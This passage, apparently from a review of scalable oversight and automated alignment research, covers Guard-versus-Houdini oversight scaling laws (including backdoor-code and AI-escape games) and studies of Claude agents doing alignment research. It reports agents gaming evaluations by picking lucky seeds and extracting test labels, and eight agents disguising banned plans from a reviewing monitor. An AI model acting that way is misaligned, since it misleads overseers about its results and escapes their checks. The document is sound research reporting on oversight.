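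The checking software and the assumptions behind a proof also need examining. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug, since fixed, that let Lean mark an absurd short proof of the theorem as correct. Lean can list every axiom a proof uses, and the list for the absurd proof contained an extra one. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, Claude's proof uses only the three standard axioms and leaves no step unproved.

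### How oversight changes as the gap in ability grows

Formal proof keeps working however much more capable the generator is than the person who relies on it. For other kinds of checking, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how success falls as the gap widens. They treat oversight as a game between a *Guard*, which tries to catch misbehaviour, and a *Houdini*, which tries to get away with it. Each model gets a rating for both roles on the Elo scale used in chess, and the Guard's chance of winning is

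p = 1 / (1 + 10^((Houdini's rating − Guard's rating)/400))

A Guard has a 50% chance of winning when its rating equals its opponent's, and a 9% chance when it is 400 points behind. Engels and colleagues then relate these ratings to each model's general ability, measured by its Elo score on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on models' answers. They assume that skill at a game stays flat until a model is able enough to play at all, then rises in a straight line, and levels off when more ability no longer helps.

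They fitted such curves to four games and calculated how often a Guard would succeed against a Houdini with 400 more points of general ability.

| Game | What the Guard has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Identify the one hostile player in a group by discussion | 13.5% |
| Debate | Pick the right side after reading a debate | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice a hidden malicious function in a program | 10.0% |
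| Wargames | Keep a fictional AI from escaping in a role-play | 9.4% |

Debate had the highest success rate, 51.7%, but random guessing would be right half the time, so the judge contributes almost nothing at this gap. The trends as models become more capable are more encouraging. More capable judges did better at debate, while more capable debaters did not get better at misleading them. In the backdoor task, the models hiding backdoors (Houdinis) improved faster than the models looking for them (Guards), because more capable models more often wrote a backdoor that worked, not because their backdoors were harder to spot.

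The estimates already allow for *nested* oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. Every step has to succeed, so the probabilities multiply. Suppose the final Houdini has 400 more points of general ability than the first Guard, and that each point of general ability adds one point to either role. If Guards have a 400-point advantage over Houdinis of equal ability, a single step succeeds 50% of the time, while two smaller steps both succeed 58% of the time. If Guards have no advantage, the figures are 9% for a single step and 6% for two. Splitting the gap therefore raises the chance of success when checking is the easier role and lowers it otherwise.

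The percentages deserve little weight because the models date from early 2025 or before, they were playing roles set by a prompt, and the games are much simpler than real oversight. The results are more useful for showing that some tasks are easier to check than others, and that a developer can measure both slopes before relying on a scheme.

### Automated alignment research

Leike's plan is for AI systems to do alignment research and for people to evaluate it. By 2026 the first half was working on problems where a score measures success. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents the problem of training a strong model with labels from a weaker one. They measured success by the *performance gap recovered*. If the weak model is 60% accurate and the strong model would reach 80% with correct labels, a method that gets the strong model to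 75% has recovered 0.75 of the gap.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods and recovered 0.23. The agents recovered 0.97 within five days, for about $18,000. Wen and colleagues spent far less time understanding and verifying the agents' ideas than they would have needed to come up with them, which supports Leike's claim that evaluating this kind of research is easier than doing it.

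However, the researchers scored the agents here against a test set with correct labels, and the agents exploited even that. Some tried many random starting points and kept whichever happened to score highest. Some worked out the correct labels by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score rose. On coding problems, where the task was to say whether a program was correct, agents ran the programs. The researchers had not predicted any of these tricks. When they tried one of the best methods on a production model, Claude Sonnet 4, the improvement was too small to distinguish from noise. They conclude that the bottleneck is shifting from having ideas to designing evaluations.

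In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner followed up with *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, in which Claude Opus 4.8 agents developed training methods to reduce ten known problems in small open models, including deception and flattery of the user. The methods reduced all ten problems, including on benchmarks the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the distance to a perfect score on deception, compared with 20% for the best idea from human researchers. The comparison favours the agents because they could test and revise about 150 methods per problem, while the human researchers could not revise the ideas they submitted.

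Model judges had a larger part in this study. One monitor read the code of every method before training and rejected forbidden shortcuts, and another compared the code with the agent's description of it. After the runs, a third monitor searched the agents' reasoning for cheating and flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods. Most of these agents had only rerun the same method hoping for a luckier score, but eight had tried to disguise a banned plan from the reviewer. None of the 39 were among the methods the researchers reported. The monitor may have missed other cases, and shared blind spots are more likely because the agents and their main monitors were the same model. Chen and colleagues also say that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

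The scores can also hide damage to a model's other abilities. The researchers rejected methods that clearly damaged general abilities, but their tests were too small to detect a drop of less than about 11 to 13 percentage points. The chosen methods lowered the score for following instructions in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. A second version of the study has a more cautious title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026).

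### Research that no score can measure

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (2026) argue that the most important parts of alignment research are not like this. They assume that the agents doing the research are not trying to deceive anyone. The problem is that some tasks have no clear criteria and people systematically misjudge them, such as using an honesty test to predict how a model will behave in situations that nobody can safely try out. Research by agents trained on people's approval will then contain the errors that people are least likely to notice. In most sciences later results expose such errors, but in alignment research the first sign of a mistake might be the release of a dangerous model.

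The second argument is about combining evidence. Suppose ten papers each double the odds that a new model is safe, starting from even odds. If the papers are independent, the probability that the model is unsafe falls to 0.1%. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that all ten depend on the same false assumption and so provide no evidence. The probability that the model is unsafe is then about 5%, fifty times higher, although no individual paper contains a mistake that a reviewer could point to. Agents that share weights and training data are likely to share such assumptions.

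Bowkis and colleagues doubt that debate solves this, because someone still has to judge how relevant each experiment is, and because existing protocols do not recombine correlated probabilities well. The prover-estimator protocol partly addresses these doubts, since its definition of stability allows for any correlation between the errors. But it requires correct probabilities for the individual claims, and in the example people are likely to get the probability of the shared assumption wrong.

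The evidence from 2026 on whether model judges can fill the gap is mostly discouraging. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) had 6,749 scientists rate hypotheses that models had derived from the scientists' own papers. Ratings by three model judges had a correlation of at most 0.35 with the scientists' ratings. The best general-purpose reward models did about as well as chance at picking which of two hypotheses a scientist had rated higher. A model trained on the scientists' ratings did better, choosing the more novel of two biology hypotheses 69% of the time. For comparison, two conference reviewers agree on which of two papers is better about 61% of the time.

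These judges were models from 2025, and the scientists are an imperfect standard because they favoured ideas that resembled their own. But newer judges have shown similar problems, as with the paper sections in *Aligning Autoresearch*. In *LitReview Arena* (2026), experts ranked human-written literature reviews first, while the model judge gave those reviews an Elo rating of 310 for overall usefulness, compared with 2,490 for GPT-5.2's. Under the Elo formula, a gap that large means the judge would almost never prefer a human review to one by GPT-5.2. The judge was more reliable at assessing whether a review covered the expected papers than whether the evidence supported the review's claims.

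*PseudoBench* (2026) provides evidence to the contrary. Three model judges and a person scored 100 pseudoscientific research reports on the same 14 criteria, which covered matters such as how well written and persuasive the reports were. The models' scores agreed closely with the person's, with weighted kappas between 0.81 and 0.92. Models can evidently apply a detailed rubric much as a person does. That ability does not help with deciding which criteria would reveal a subtle error, a step that Bowkis and colleagues expect people to get wrong.

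Checking a whole research project also differs from comparing two texts. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) points out that the judge has to read a long report, search the files behind it and decide whether they support each statement.

The favourable and unfavourable results are compatible because they concern different kinds of output. Where a held-out measurement exists, agents can already do useful alignment research, and model judges only need to catch cheating. Where none exists, the false acceptance rate of any judge is unknown, so the filtering rule can't limit the error rate. Bowkis and colleagues suggest ways to measure the false acceptance rate on substitute tasks. Researchers could take questions that only experts can settle and test how much a scheme helps non-experts answer them. They could also have some models hide errors in papers while other models, working with people, try to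 find them.
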